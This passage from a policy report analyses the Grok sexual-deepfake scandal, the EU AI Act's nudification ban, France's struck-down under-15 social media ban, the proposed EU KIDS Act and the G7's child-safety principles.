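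A better test would compare start-ups within Europe. If funding for makers of high-risk products such as recruitment tools fell behind funding for makers of shopping assistants, and the same gap did not open in the United States, the Act would be the likely cause. The 16-month delay to the Act's rules for recruitment tools allows a second test. If the Act had been holding investors back, funding for makers of these tools should have recovered once the delay became likely. Researchers would need at least a year or two of funding data after the amendment to detect that recovery.

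## Grok's sexualised images and the European response

Seven weeks before Macron called Europe a "safe space", users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photos. Elon Musk's company xAI had built the chatbot into X, which Musk also owns. Reporters linked Macron's promise to protect children to these events. The Hans India's *Macron defends EU AI rules* also cites research by Unicef and Interpol in 11 countries, where at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Grok was only one source of sexual deepfakes, but The New York Times (2026) found that it produced more in a few days than the collections on other deepfake websites contained.

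### How many images Grok made

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users change photos of real people by typing a request. Typical requests were "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Grok posted the results publicly on X.

The most widely quoted estimate is about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports, and scaled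 up:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The figure for children depends on far fewer images. If 23,000 of 4.6 million images showed children, the sample contained only about 100 such images. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. Judging age from an image adds uncertainty. The CCDH used AI to help analyse the images, and a spokesperson said that people had reviewed the sample.

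The CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly. It counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions and of people in underwear or swimwear, whether or not they had consented. The three million therefore include some pictures that few people would call abuse. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats all 23,000 pictures of children as child sexual abuse material. The estimate does not support this, because a picture of a child in swimwear is not always illegal.

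In a more cautious count, The New York Times estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The count covered nine days and left out men and children, so its lower number does not contradict the CCDH's.

X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on using it to undress people in images on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A day later, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X, according to SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

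The new limits did not end the problem either. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

Vergnolle blames xAI's priorities more than any technical difficulty. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

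### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026, under the Digital Services Act. The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and to reduce those risks. The Commission therefore has to show that X failed to deal with a danger it should have foreseen, but not that each picture was illegal. It can then fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

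X had published three annual risk reports by then, and none of them assessed Grok. X could argue that Grok is a separate service provided by another company. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between the two and concluded that X should have included all three variants of Grok, because each is either part of X or a system related to it. Her reading is persuasive for the Grok that answers users inside X, since the harm came from combining an image editor with a social network, but it is less obvious for Grok's own website.

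One of the reports described child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and the controls against it as sufficient. To protect minors, the reports focused mostly on checking users' ages and access to the platform. Those checks would not have helped the children in these pictures, because someone else could upload their photos even if the children had no account.

On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle described the case as still undecided. Ten months is not unusual for such a case, since the Commission took two years to fine X €120 million in December 2025 over its transparency duties. But the facts about Grok were public from the first week, and sexual images of children are among the least disputed kinds of illegal content. If Europe is a "safe space", it has so far been slow to protect the people in the pictures.

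The Irish data protection authority, which supervises X because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, opened a separate inquiry on 17 February, the day Macron arrived in India. It concerns the use of people's photos without a legal basis under the GDPR.

### The French investigation and steps in other countries

France treated the case as a possible crime. Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since July 2025 over its algorithm, and in January 2026 they extended the investigation to the sexual deepfakes. On 3 February police searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors asked Musk and the company's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to attend voluntary interviews in April. In March, a Le Monde article cited by Vergnolle reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. A criminal court can punish individuals, whereas the Commission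 can only fine the company.

India acted before any of the European authorities had opened a case. On 2 January its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to review Grok, remove unlawful images and report back. It warned that X could lose the legal protection platforms normally have from liability for what their users post. About a week later, Indian officials said X had blocked some 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. The removals did not settle whether a platform is liable for images that its own chatbot makes.

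Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Its latest public criticism, a warning to X in October, was mostly about illegal hate and terrorist content rather than Grok's sexualised images, though it acknowledged that moderation had become faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

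American authorities, including California's attorney general, also investigated. In private lawsuits, plaintiffs accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". According to Clubic, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public.

### The gap in the AI Act

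When the scandal broke, the AI Act did not ban software that makes fake nude images of real people. Its rule on deepfakes only required users to disclose them, so a correctly labelled fake nude would have complied, and the rule did not apply until August 2026. The Act's duties for the most powerful models might have covered Grok's underlying model, but the Commission could not enforce them until August either.

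Other laws dealt with the people who made or shared an image and the platforms that hosted it. Victims had to find the images and report them. No EU rule clearly prohibited a company from supplying the tool that made them.

Undressing apps had been spreading for years before Grok and had become simple enough for children to use (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban. Members of the European Parliament pushed for one after the scandal, and the law that delayed the high-risk duties in July 2026 also added the ban to the Act's list of prohibited practices.

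### What the new ban covers

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains the ban's limits.

| What someone uses AI to make | Position under the ban |
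|---|---|
| A realistic nude of an identifiable adult who has not consented | Banned |
| A realistic picture of the same adult in a bikini | Not covered if no intimate parts are visible |
| A cartoonish or physically impossible nude | Not covered as intimate material |
| A nude of an invented adult | Not covered |
| A copy of an existing nude photo with a new background | Not covered, because it reveals nothing more |
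| Child sexual abuse material, even if entirely synthetic | Banned, except for uses that national law permits, such as police work and safety testing |

The rule on bikini pictures matters most for Grok, because "Put her in a bikini" was one of the requests that made the scandal notorious. The CCDH included such pictures in its count of three million. The new ban would not cover bikini pictures of adults unless they also exposed intimate parts. Nobody has published a count that separates the pictures that do from those that don't, so it is unclear how much of what Grok produced in January would now be illegal under the AI Act.

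The ban applies to both providers and deployers. A provider may not sell or offer a system intended for making such material. It also may not offer a general system if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer may not use any system for this purpose, even a lawful one whose safeguards it has bypassed. The AI Act does not cover private use, so it does not apply to a pupil who uses AI to undress a classmate in an image for private amusement, but the pupil can still be prosecuted under national criminal law.

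Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for a large company. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The AI Office would handle a new case against Grok on X, because X is a very large platform. National authorities deal with most independent apps.

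### An app built to undress people

A website that offers to remove a woman's clothes in an uploaded photo is designed to make intimate images, so it is illegal unless it can reliably obtain and prove her consent. Most such sites ask the uploader to tick a box saying that she agreed. Anyone can tick the box, so ticking it doesn't prove she consented, and a site with no better check is almost certainly breaking the law.

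Even so, Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The investigation also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman who does not exist, to avoid harming anyone. None of them rejected it, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude for free. The ban does not cover nudes of invented people, so these results do not prove a breach, but they do show that the sites had no filter against nudity. Nothing in them suggests that the sites would have treated a photo of a real woman differently.

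Only one of the ten sites appeared to have gone offline, and it operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras", said Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the authorities had known the date since July and some were not ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in late November, 81 members of the Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Ireland's AI Office was five months old. Germany's regulator was better prepared, with more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act.

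Fines do little against site owners who hide abroad, so the authorities will need help from the companies that keep these sites running. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on services from Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps away from users. This is probably the EU's most effective form of pressure, because an undressing site can move its server more easily than it can replace Google as a source of visitors.

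For *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. That count includes old search results that may never have led to an image. They found live fake images of eight members, all women, and pages for 22 members that placed a link to an undressing tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. They want the ban to cover these "gateway" pages. They also criticise EU law for setting no fixed deadline for removal, whereas American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

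### A general image model with weak safeguards

A harder case is a company that offers an image editor for holiday photos and advertises nothing sexual. Suppose it blocks the word "naked", but users discover that "make the swimsuit transparent" works nearly every time. An authority would have to answer three questions:

1. Could the company have foreseen the misuse? After Grok, it could hardly deny this.
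2. Can users reproduce the result? One freak image would not count, but a phrase that works nearly every time does.
3. Are the safeguards reasonable and adequate? They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

The company fails on the third point because it blocks only a single word, far less than its competitors do. It could train the model to refuse, check each finished picture for nudity before showing it, and suspend users who keep trying. It must also fix workarounds once people report them. If a determined user still produces a nude after all this, the company has not necessarily broken the law, but a professional who deliberately produces one has. An advertising agency that uses the same weak editor for ordinary holiday pictures commits no offence.

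Nobody knows yet how good a safeguard has to be. OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, but researchers showed in October that users could get around their safeguards too, as Koever notes. If "state of the art" means whatever the largest companies do, safeguards with these weaknesses would meet the legal standard. Few image models could stay on sale if it means near-perfect prevention. The Commission has published draft guidelines, and companies and campaigners can comment on them until 8 January 2027.

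Open models, which anyone can download and change, need different treatment because their developers cannot monitor how they are used on other people's computers. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated systems, warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse, which would hurt open research and favour the biggest companies. Under the law, Koever explains, someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. This is fair to developers, but it leaves the authorities to pursue small, often anonymous operators. Two of the sites that Mantzarlis tested sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, the open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

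### The free-speech objection

X has presented much of the European action as an attack on speech. When police searched its Paris offices, the company called the search political and said it endangered free speech. Two weeks later, in New Delhi, Macron dismissed the platforms' free-speech defence as "bullshit" because their algorithms are secret.

Macron's argument is reasonable when applied to social media feeds. A company that secretly decides which posts millions of people see is already shaping public debate, and a regulator can ask how it does so without silencing anyone. Secrecy is a reason to demand disclosure, but it does not make users' opinions less worth protecting. The argument has little to do with Grok, where the main harm came from a tool that openly did what users asked.

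The American government rejects even the demand for disclosure. The EU fined X €120 million over transparency, which is what Macron was asking for, and in September the American government said it would join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The European Union has a better defence of the nudification ban than Macron's. In the preamble, it acknowledges that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but argues that this is justified because the ban is narrow. The ban applies only to realistic sexual or intimate depictions, not to text, and adults can consent to images of themselves.

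Under the ban, a satirist who wants to use AI to make a realistic picture of a naked president now needs the president's consent, however political the joke. Companies that risk losing 7 per cent of their turnover will also tend to block more than the law requires, including some nude art and images made with adults' consent. These losses are small compared with the harm to a person whose face appears in fake pornography.

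The American objection about censorship has more force against wider use of the Digital Services Act, particularly in cases about disinformation. Vergnolle sees the Grok case as a test of whether the Commission can later act on disinformation and addictive design. To rule against X over Grok, the Commission need only find that the company ignored the risks of an undressing tool. In a disinformation case, it would have to decide how much a platform should do about claims that some users sincerely believe.

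## Age limits for social media: the French law and the EU KIDS Act

The ban that Macron announced in New Delhi covers children's own use of social networks, not photos of children that other people upload. The French Parliament passed it for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in August, before it had applied to anyone. In September the European Commission proposed an EU-wide limit, which is not yet law. As of early December, no French age limit barred 14-year-olds from using TikTok.

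### The French bill from January to August

Laure Miller, a deputy from Macron's party, introduced the bill on 18 November 2025. The Conseil d'État, which advises on the legality of French bills, examined it on 8 January 2026 (*Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs*, 2026). The National Assembly passed the bill on 26 January, three weeks before Macron travelled to India. The Senate later passed its own version.

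EU countries have to show the Commission their draft rules on online services before adopting them, so it can check them against EU law. In early July the Commission found the French bill not fully compatible with EU law, though it supported the aim, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Interdiction des réseaux* (2026). Clubic's *Bruxelles retoque la loi sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026) reported a conflict with the Digital Services Act and doubts about the role the bill gave to Arcom, the French media regulator. The French parliament had until 10 August to revise the text.

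Deputies and senators agreed on a joint version on 20 July, according to LCP's *Les parlementaires d'accord pour interdire l'ensemble des réseaux sociaux*, and Parliament adopted it the next day. The Sénat had wanted a French authority to report suspected breaches by platforms based elsewhere in the EU to the bodies that enforce the Digital Services Act. The final text, published as the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026), drops this provision and keeps only the ban, a short list of exemptions and the starting dates. The ban would have covered new accounts from 1 September 2026 and existing ones from 1 January 2027.

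Deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise and from the Socialist Party then asked the Constitutional Council to review the ban. Any 60 deputies can request a review before the president signs a law. The Council ruled on 14 August that the ban was unconstitutional. Its president, Richard Ferrand, is a long-standing ally of Macron, who appointed him in 2025, so the ruling is hard to dismiss as the work of political opponents.

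The rest of the law took effect without the social media ban. According to IREDIC's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026), a note from a French university institute for media law, Macron signed it on 24 August. Its main remaining measure extends the ban on mobile phones in schools to lycées, which pupils usually enter at about 15.

### Which services the ban would have covered

Parliament took its definitions from EU law. The ban applied only to services that were both online platforms and social networks. An online platform stores what users post and shows it to the public. A social network lets users communicate with each other, share content, and discover other people and content, for instance through recommendations.

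*Observations du Gouvernement* (2026), the defence that the French government sent to the Constitutional Council on 5 August, explains how these tests would work.

| Service | Position of an under-15, according to the government |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, Snapchat, LinkedIn | No access |
| Private messages on WhatsApp or Telegram | Access |
| "Communities" on WhatsApp and public channels on Telegram | No access |
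| Readers' comments on a newspaper's website | Access |
| Many help forums, for example on home repairs | Access, because they lack some of the three functions |
| GitHub, a site for sharing software code | Access, because of an exemption for open-source projects |

The other exemptions covered online encyclopaedias and educational or scientific directories. A 13-year-old could therefore have read Wikipedia and sent private messages on WhatsApp, but could not have followed a public channel on Telegram.

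### Who would have had to check ages

The law applied to children rather than companies. It did not require platforms such as TikTok to check users' ages, and it set no penalty for allowing children to use them. The government said it deliberately left out these duties because France has no power to impose them.

The Digital Services Act fully harmonises the duties of online platforms to protect minors, so national parliaments may not add duties of their own. Otherwise a platform might need 27 different systems for checking ages. A French law of July 2023 required social networks to turn away under-15s who lacked a parent's permission, but the government now concedes that it could not apply the law because of EU rules.

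Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, governments choose only the minimum age. Once a country has set it, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to enforce it with suitable age checks. France was relying on Brussels to make the companies enforce the age France chose.

The plan had a weakness even before the court ruled. *EU-Kommission bremst Macron* (Meineck, 2026), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org on 29 July, reported the Commission's reminder that individual countries cannot currently oblige platforms to check ages. Meineck thought this could make national bans ineffective. The two positions are compatible in principle, but the guidelines only explain how the Commission interprets the Digital Services Act. A platform that did little to check ages could have argued in court that the guidelines do not bind it, and France could not have fined it under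 the new law.

Age assurance can take three forms. With self-declaration, the user types in a date of birth, which any child can falsify. With age estimation, software estimates age from a selfie or from how someone uses the service. This requires no documents, but it is least reliable near the legal age limit, since it is hard to tell from a face whether a child is 14 or 15. Age verification relies on a trusted source, such as a passport, a bank or an official app. It is the most accurate form but requires the most sensitive information.

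### Why the Constitutional Council rejected the ban

The judges accepted that protecting children can justify restricting their access to social networks. But they objected to how Parliament had done it, and gave three reasons in *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2026).

The judges first criticised the ban for treating all social networks alike, regardless of their features, dangers and safeguards. They thought it could cover leisure and self-help communities, messaging apps and online games with strong social functions, even where nobody had established a risk to children. The government had assured them that private messages and many forums were exempt, but the judges evidently read the ban's definitions more broadly, and a cautious company might have too.

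The ban also applied however mature a child was, and parents could not lift it, limit it or allow even one service.

The third reason was privacy. A website cannot identify 14-year-olds without checking everyone's age, so the ban would have made adults prove theirs too. Parliament had set no conditions or limits for this proof. Dropping rules for platforms had made the law easier to reconcile with EU law but left nothing in the text to protect users' data.

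The government had warned the court that if French law must contain safeguards for age checks, but only the EU may regulate those checks, then France cannot set an age limit at all, even though EU law allows it to. The judges did not explain how Parliament could resolve this conflict. Their position is still understandable from the user's side, because someone who has to upload a passport needs it protected, whichever legislature is responsible.

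### France's second attempt

On 17 August Macron asked his prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, for a "legally robust" new version, according to Satellifacts' *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux -15 ans* (2026). *Macron asks Brussels for an under-15s social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 8 September that he had also asked Ursula von der Leyen for an EU-wide ban.

Six days later France sent the Commission a softer national draft. It would let teenagers between 13 and 15 use social networks if their parents agreed, according to Euractiv's *La France opte pour des restrictions moins strictes sur les réseaux sociaux*. The draft targets addictive features more than whole platforms, according to Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026). These changes address two of the court's objections.

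But they could reopen the dispute with Brussels. The Commission had told France that it could set a minimum age as long as it did not give platforms new duties on age checks or parental consent. If a 14-year-old needs permission to use Instagram, someone has to verify that permission, most obviously Instagram itself. France could leave out verification and trust families to comply, but the rule would then have little effect.

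EU rules normally require a government to wait at least three months after submitting such a draft, so Parliament could not have adopted this one before mid-December. By then the Commission had proposed a law that could make the draft unnecessary.

### The EU KIDS Act

The Commission published the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, three days after receiving the French draft. The proposal uses both the minimum age of 13 that an EU expert panel had recommended in July and the minimum age of 15 that Macron wanted.

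| Age | What the proposal would allow |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No social media account |
| 13 and 14 | A limited account, reached through a parent's or guardian's account, for an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | A full account, on a service without the design features that the proposal bans for minors |

This explains why some reports describe a ban for under-13s and others a limit of 15. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* refers to limits on "autonomous account creation" below 15. A 13-year-old could watch videos on a child-friendly service under a parent's supervision, but could not open their own account until 15. The proposal sets the age limit Macron wanted, with an exception for parents like the one in his own revised draft.

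The proposal would also ban some platform features for users up to the age of 18, even with a parent's permission. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, says these include infinite scrolling, feeds based on profiling, reward tricks, notifications during sleeping hours and unsolicited contact from strangers.

The KIDS Act's rules extend beyond social networks to video-sharing services, online games, chatbots, and AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. A very large AI companion service that messaged a 16-year-old at two in the morning to draw her back into a conversation would break the rule on notifications. App stores would also have to be "safe by design", according to Euronews' *EU Kids Act* (2026).

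According to LaCasse, the design duties apply to very large platforms, which the Digital Services Act defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small companion app could therefore be exempt, even if it is riskier for a lonely teenager than a well-known network.

#### The burden of proof and the fines

In the Grok case, the Commission has to show that X failed to deal with a risk. The KIDS Act would reverse this burden of proof, so a very large platform would have to show that its product is safe for children.

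A company would first send the Commission a plan for complying with the law. An independent auditor would examine each new product or service, and the Commission could order changes based on the auditor's report. If the Commission suspected a breach, it would have to finish its investigation within 90 days. The maximum fine would be 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, the same as under the Digital Services Act. For Alphabet, which owns YouTube, that would be about $24 billion. Platforms would also pay a fee towards their supervision.

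The new burden of proof will probably work better for the listed features than for a general promise of safety. A company could show that it has switched off infinite scrolling, but it could hardly show that its service harms no child, because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does.

#### The proposal's progress

The KIDS Act is still a proposal, and the European Commission is collecting comments on it, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*.

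Some EU governments have started to object to the KIDS Act. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*, reported in late November that Estonia rejects age limits altogether. Several countries criticise the parent-linked accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds. Germany and others have doubts about requiring adults to prove custody of a child. Luxembourg has asked for a coherent set of rules, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls For Coherent Regulatory Framework as Part of EU Kids Act* (2026). The request is reasonable because the same platform is already subject to the Digital Services Act, the GDPR and, for its chatbots, the AI Act.

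France may not get a minimum age of 15, because other governments can outvote it, but Estonia cannot block the law alone. The parent-linked accounts seem more likely to be dropped than the age limit, but without them the negotiators would have to choose between 13 and 15.

### A 14-year-old in Lyon under each set of rules

Take a girl in Lyon who turned 14 in June 2026 and has had a TikTok account since she was 13.

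| Rules | Her account | Her parents' role |
|---|---|---|
| French law as Parliament passed it | Illegal from 1 January 2027 until her 15th birthday in June | None |
| Position in early December 2026 | No French age limit | They set their own rules at home |
| Revised French draft | Allowed with permission | They decide whether she may use it |
| Proposed EU KIDS Act | Replaced by a limited account for an hour a day | She reaches it through their account |

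The July law would have barred children under 15 from opening new accounts on platforms such as Instagram from 1 September. They could have kept existing accounts through the autumn, but platforms such as TikTok would have had to identify users under 15 by January. Parents would have had to prove their own ages to keep using the platforms, and could not have given their children permission to return, even for a school project.

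The ruling in August removed these restrictions. TikTok still has to protect her under the Digital Services Act, as it must all minors. The surviving part of the French law, which restricts phone use in lycées, will apply to her when she starts at one in September 2027.

The KIDS Act would affect her more, because it would change the service itself as well as her account. One of her parents would have to prove their relationship to her and open an account, even if they did not want one. She could watch suitable videos for an hour a day. At 15 she could open a full account, without infinite scrolling or alerts at night.

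She will probably be too old for the parent-linked account before the KIDS Act applies. The amendment that delayed parts of the AI Act took eight months from proposal to publication, even though the EU was in a hurry. At that speed, the KIDS Act would be published in May 2027, a month before her 15th birthday, and platforms would then need time to prepare. Her ten-year-old brother is more likely to grow up under the Act.

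### What health research can support

An age limit improves children's health only if social media harms them and the limit makes them use less of it. The evidence that social media harms children is much stronger than the evidence that age limits reduce their use of it, though French ministers sometimes relied on studies that do not fit their law.

Their most important source is a December 2025 report from ANSES, the French health and safety agency, which drew on more than a thousand studies. According to the government's summary, ANSES found that social media harms adolescents by disturbing their sleep, encouraging them to compare themselves with others, and exposing them to violent content and bullying. The evidence on body image is among the strongest because it includes experiments in which people reduced or stopped their use. Their dissatisfaction with their bodies and their symptoms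 of eating disorders fell afterwards, which suggests that social media was part of the cause.

Many other findings are only associations. The government cites a study of 8,006 Americans aged 11 and 12, in which each extra hour on social media was linked to a higher risk of trying drugs or other psychoactive substances. Children who take more risks may simply spend more time online. The footnote for this study also gives the title of a paper on suicidal thoughts, so the judges would have had trouble checking it.

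The government's defence included an estimate from a computer simulation by Hoertel and colleagues (2025) that excessive social media use in adolescence could cause nearly 600,000 extra episodes of depression over the lifetimes of French people born between 1990 and 2012. They also estimated that limiting use could reduce the share of people who ever become depressed by 12.0 to 14.7 per cent. Simulations of this kind assign imaginary people a risk of depression that depends partly on their social media use. They can show how large the problem would be if that effect is real, but not whether it is real. The study also concerns excessive use, whereas the French ban would have applied even to a child who spent ten minutes a day on Snapchat.

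A randomised trial is better evidence, because chance decides who changes their habits. Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024), whom the government also cites, studied 89 Danish families with 181 children. Half the families cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week per person and gave up their smartphones. After two weeks, their children had fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties than those in the other families. But parents and children together gave up nearly all their leisure screen time, which is a much bigger change than a girl makes when she loses TikTok and switches to video games.

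The government also pointed to work by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who followed 4,285 American children. Those whose use became compulsive, for example those who could not stop when they wanted to, had a higher risk of suicidal behaviour. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict this risk. These findings support rules against addictive design more than they support the KIDS Act's limit of an hour a day.

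The harm also includes harassment. A French helpline received 160,000 reports of it in 2024, three times as many as the year before, and 44 per cent of the victims were under 15. An age limit might have protected some of them, but bullying also happens in private messages, which the French law did not restrict.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social networks since December 2025. The ban is the first large test of whether such a law changes what teenagers do.

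Teenagers have found relatively easy ways around Australia's ban, according to an evaluation of its first three months by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, cited by LaCasse. Australia has since moved to double the fines for breaches, according to a headline in Lecourrier.vn. This suggests that the government blames the platforms at least as much as the children.

An age limit can work even if many children evade it. If half of all 13-year-olds stopped using social media and the other half found a way in, evasion would be widespread, but the law would still have changed many lives. Judging the law requires knowing how many children stopped, what they did instead, and whether they slept or felt better. Three months is too short to assess changes in sleep or wellbeing. The children who gain most may be those who never open an account, so researchers will have to follow 11- and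 12-year-olds for several years.

The Australian results apply only partly to Europe. Australia's law works mainly by keeping children off social media, so a child who gets on anyway is exposed to most of what the law was meant to prevent. The KIDS Act would also remove some of the most addictive features for users a platform knows to be minors.

### Privacy, evasion and children's rights

LaCasse quotes a warning from CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, that collecting identity documents and data linking children to their parents would create "an attractive target for cybercriminals". The group's members have an interest in avoiding the law, but LaCasse also quotes Agustín Reyna, who heads the European Consumer Organisation, as saying that age verification was "not a silver bullet" and would raise serious privacy concerns.

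The Commission expected to release its own age verification app by the end of 2026. A user proves her age once, for example with a passport, and the app stores a digital certificate. When a platform requests proof of age, the app confirms only that she is old enough, without sharing her name or date of birth. The code is open source, so independent experts can inspect it.

This is a good answer for a 30-year-old who wants to keep using Instagram, provided platforms use the tool. LaCasse describes it as one of several acceptable methods, so a company could choose another that collects more data. It is a weaker answer for the accounts of 13- and 14-year-olds. An app can reduce age to a yes or no, but somebody still has to establish that a particular adult is responsible for the child, which is difficult when parents are separated or a grandparent is raising the child. Germany's doubts about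 proof of custody are therefore well founded.

Children who evade an age limit by lying about their age also lose the protections meant for minors. A 12-year-old who passes as 25 gets the adult version of the service, with infinite scrolling, targeted recommendations and messages from strangers. The stricter the rules for minors, the more protection a child loses by lying. The best counterargument is that most children want to be where their friends are. If enough classmates stay away, the others have less reason to cheat, and parents who say no are no longer isolating their child. This would depend on most children complying, which has not yet been shown in Australia.

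The Conseil constitutionnel accepted the objection based on children's rights. It held that freedom of expression includes the freedom to use online services, because people now take part in democratic life through them. A teenager may use social media to organise a climate protest, or to find other gay teenagers when there are none in her village. Supporters of age limits reply that children also have a right to protection, and that companies designed these services to hold children's attention rather than to help them speak. Both rights have constitutional rank in France, so the dispute is about whether a particular limit goes further than necessary.

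By that standard the KIDS Act is better than the French law. It gives parents of 13- and 14-year-olds a role, sets a framework for age checks, and allows full access at 15. But for under-13s it has the same weakness as the French ban, because parents cannot make an exception. French judges could not strike down an EU regulation as they did the national law, so a challenge would go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may weigh the same rights differently.

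A law could also regulate the services rather than children's access to them. When Socialist Party deputies challenged the French ban, they fully shared the aim of protecting children but blamed particular features, such as infinite scrolling and weak moderation (PS, 2026). If rules on such features applied to every user, nobody would have to prove their age, but adults would also lose features that many of them like. At the end of October the Assembly's European affairs committee voted unanimously for an EU-wide ban on addictive mechanisms, according to Satellifacts' *Assemblée nationale* (2026). Marietta Karamanli, the deputy who proposed the resolution, had signed the challenge that helped to bring down Macron's law.

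## The child-protection pledge at the G7 and in India

In New Delhi, Macron promised to use France's G7 presidency to protect children from "AI and digital abuse" and called for a "new coalition of willings" to help. Four months later, every G7 government, including the American one, accepted a text on children's safety online. The text specifies no minimum age for social media and gives nobody the power to fine a company. The coalition is harder to define because its supposed members want different things.

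Other speakers also raised child protection. Modi had asked for AI that is safe for children, and in the Digital Watch transcript Macron tells António Guterres, who had just spoken, "You just mentioned it". Macron argued that children should not be exposed online to "what is legally forbidden in the real world". This is a good reason to keep pornography away from them, since shops may not sell it to them either. It is a weaker reason for a social media ban, because no law stops a 14-year-old from chatting with friends or watching dance videos offline.

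### The ministers' principles of May 2026

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. Their declaration listed a safer online space for minors as the last of four priorities, after AI security, AI adoption by smaller companies, and the resilience and resource use of the digital sector. India attended as a guest, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

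The talks took months, but child protection was the easier subject. The main disagreement with Washington was over AI's energy use, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), an AFP report.

The G7 ministers' *Common Set of Principles Defining a Safer and More Secure Digital Space for Minors* (2026) sets out seven principles. Age assurance should keep minors away from products that are illegal for them, such as pornography or alcohol, and make other risky services suit their age. Default settings should stop strangers from locating or contacting a child. Recommendation systems "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online", which challenges how most social networks make money. The remaining principles cover sexual abuse images, parental controls, digital education, risk assessment and cooperation with researchers.

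Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, said the declaration would leave platforms "no choice but to change their way of working", but the text does not support her claim. The ministers only "call on" companies to act, and they note that countries "may take their own unique approaches". In its *Note to Correspondents* (2026), UNICEF welcomed the principles as the first shared approach of the world's largest economies, but asked for an implementation plan with "clear timelines and accountability".

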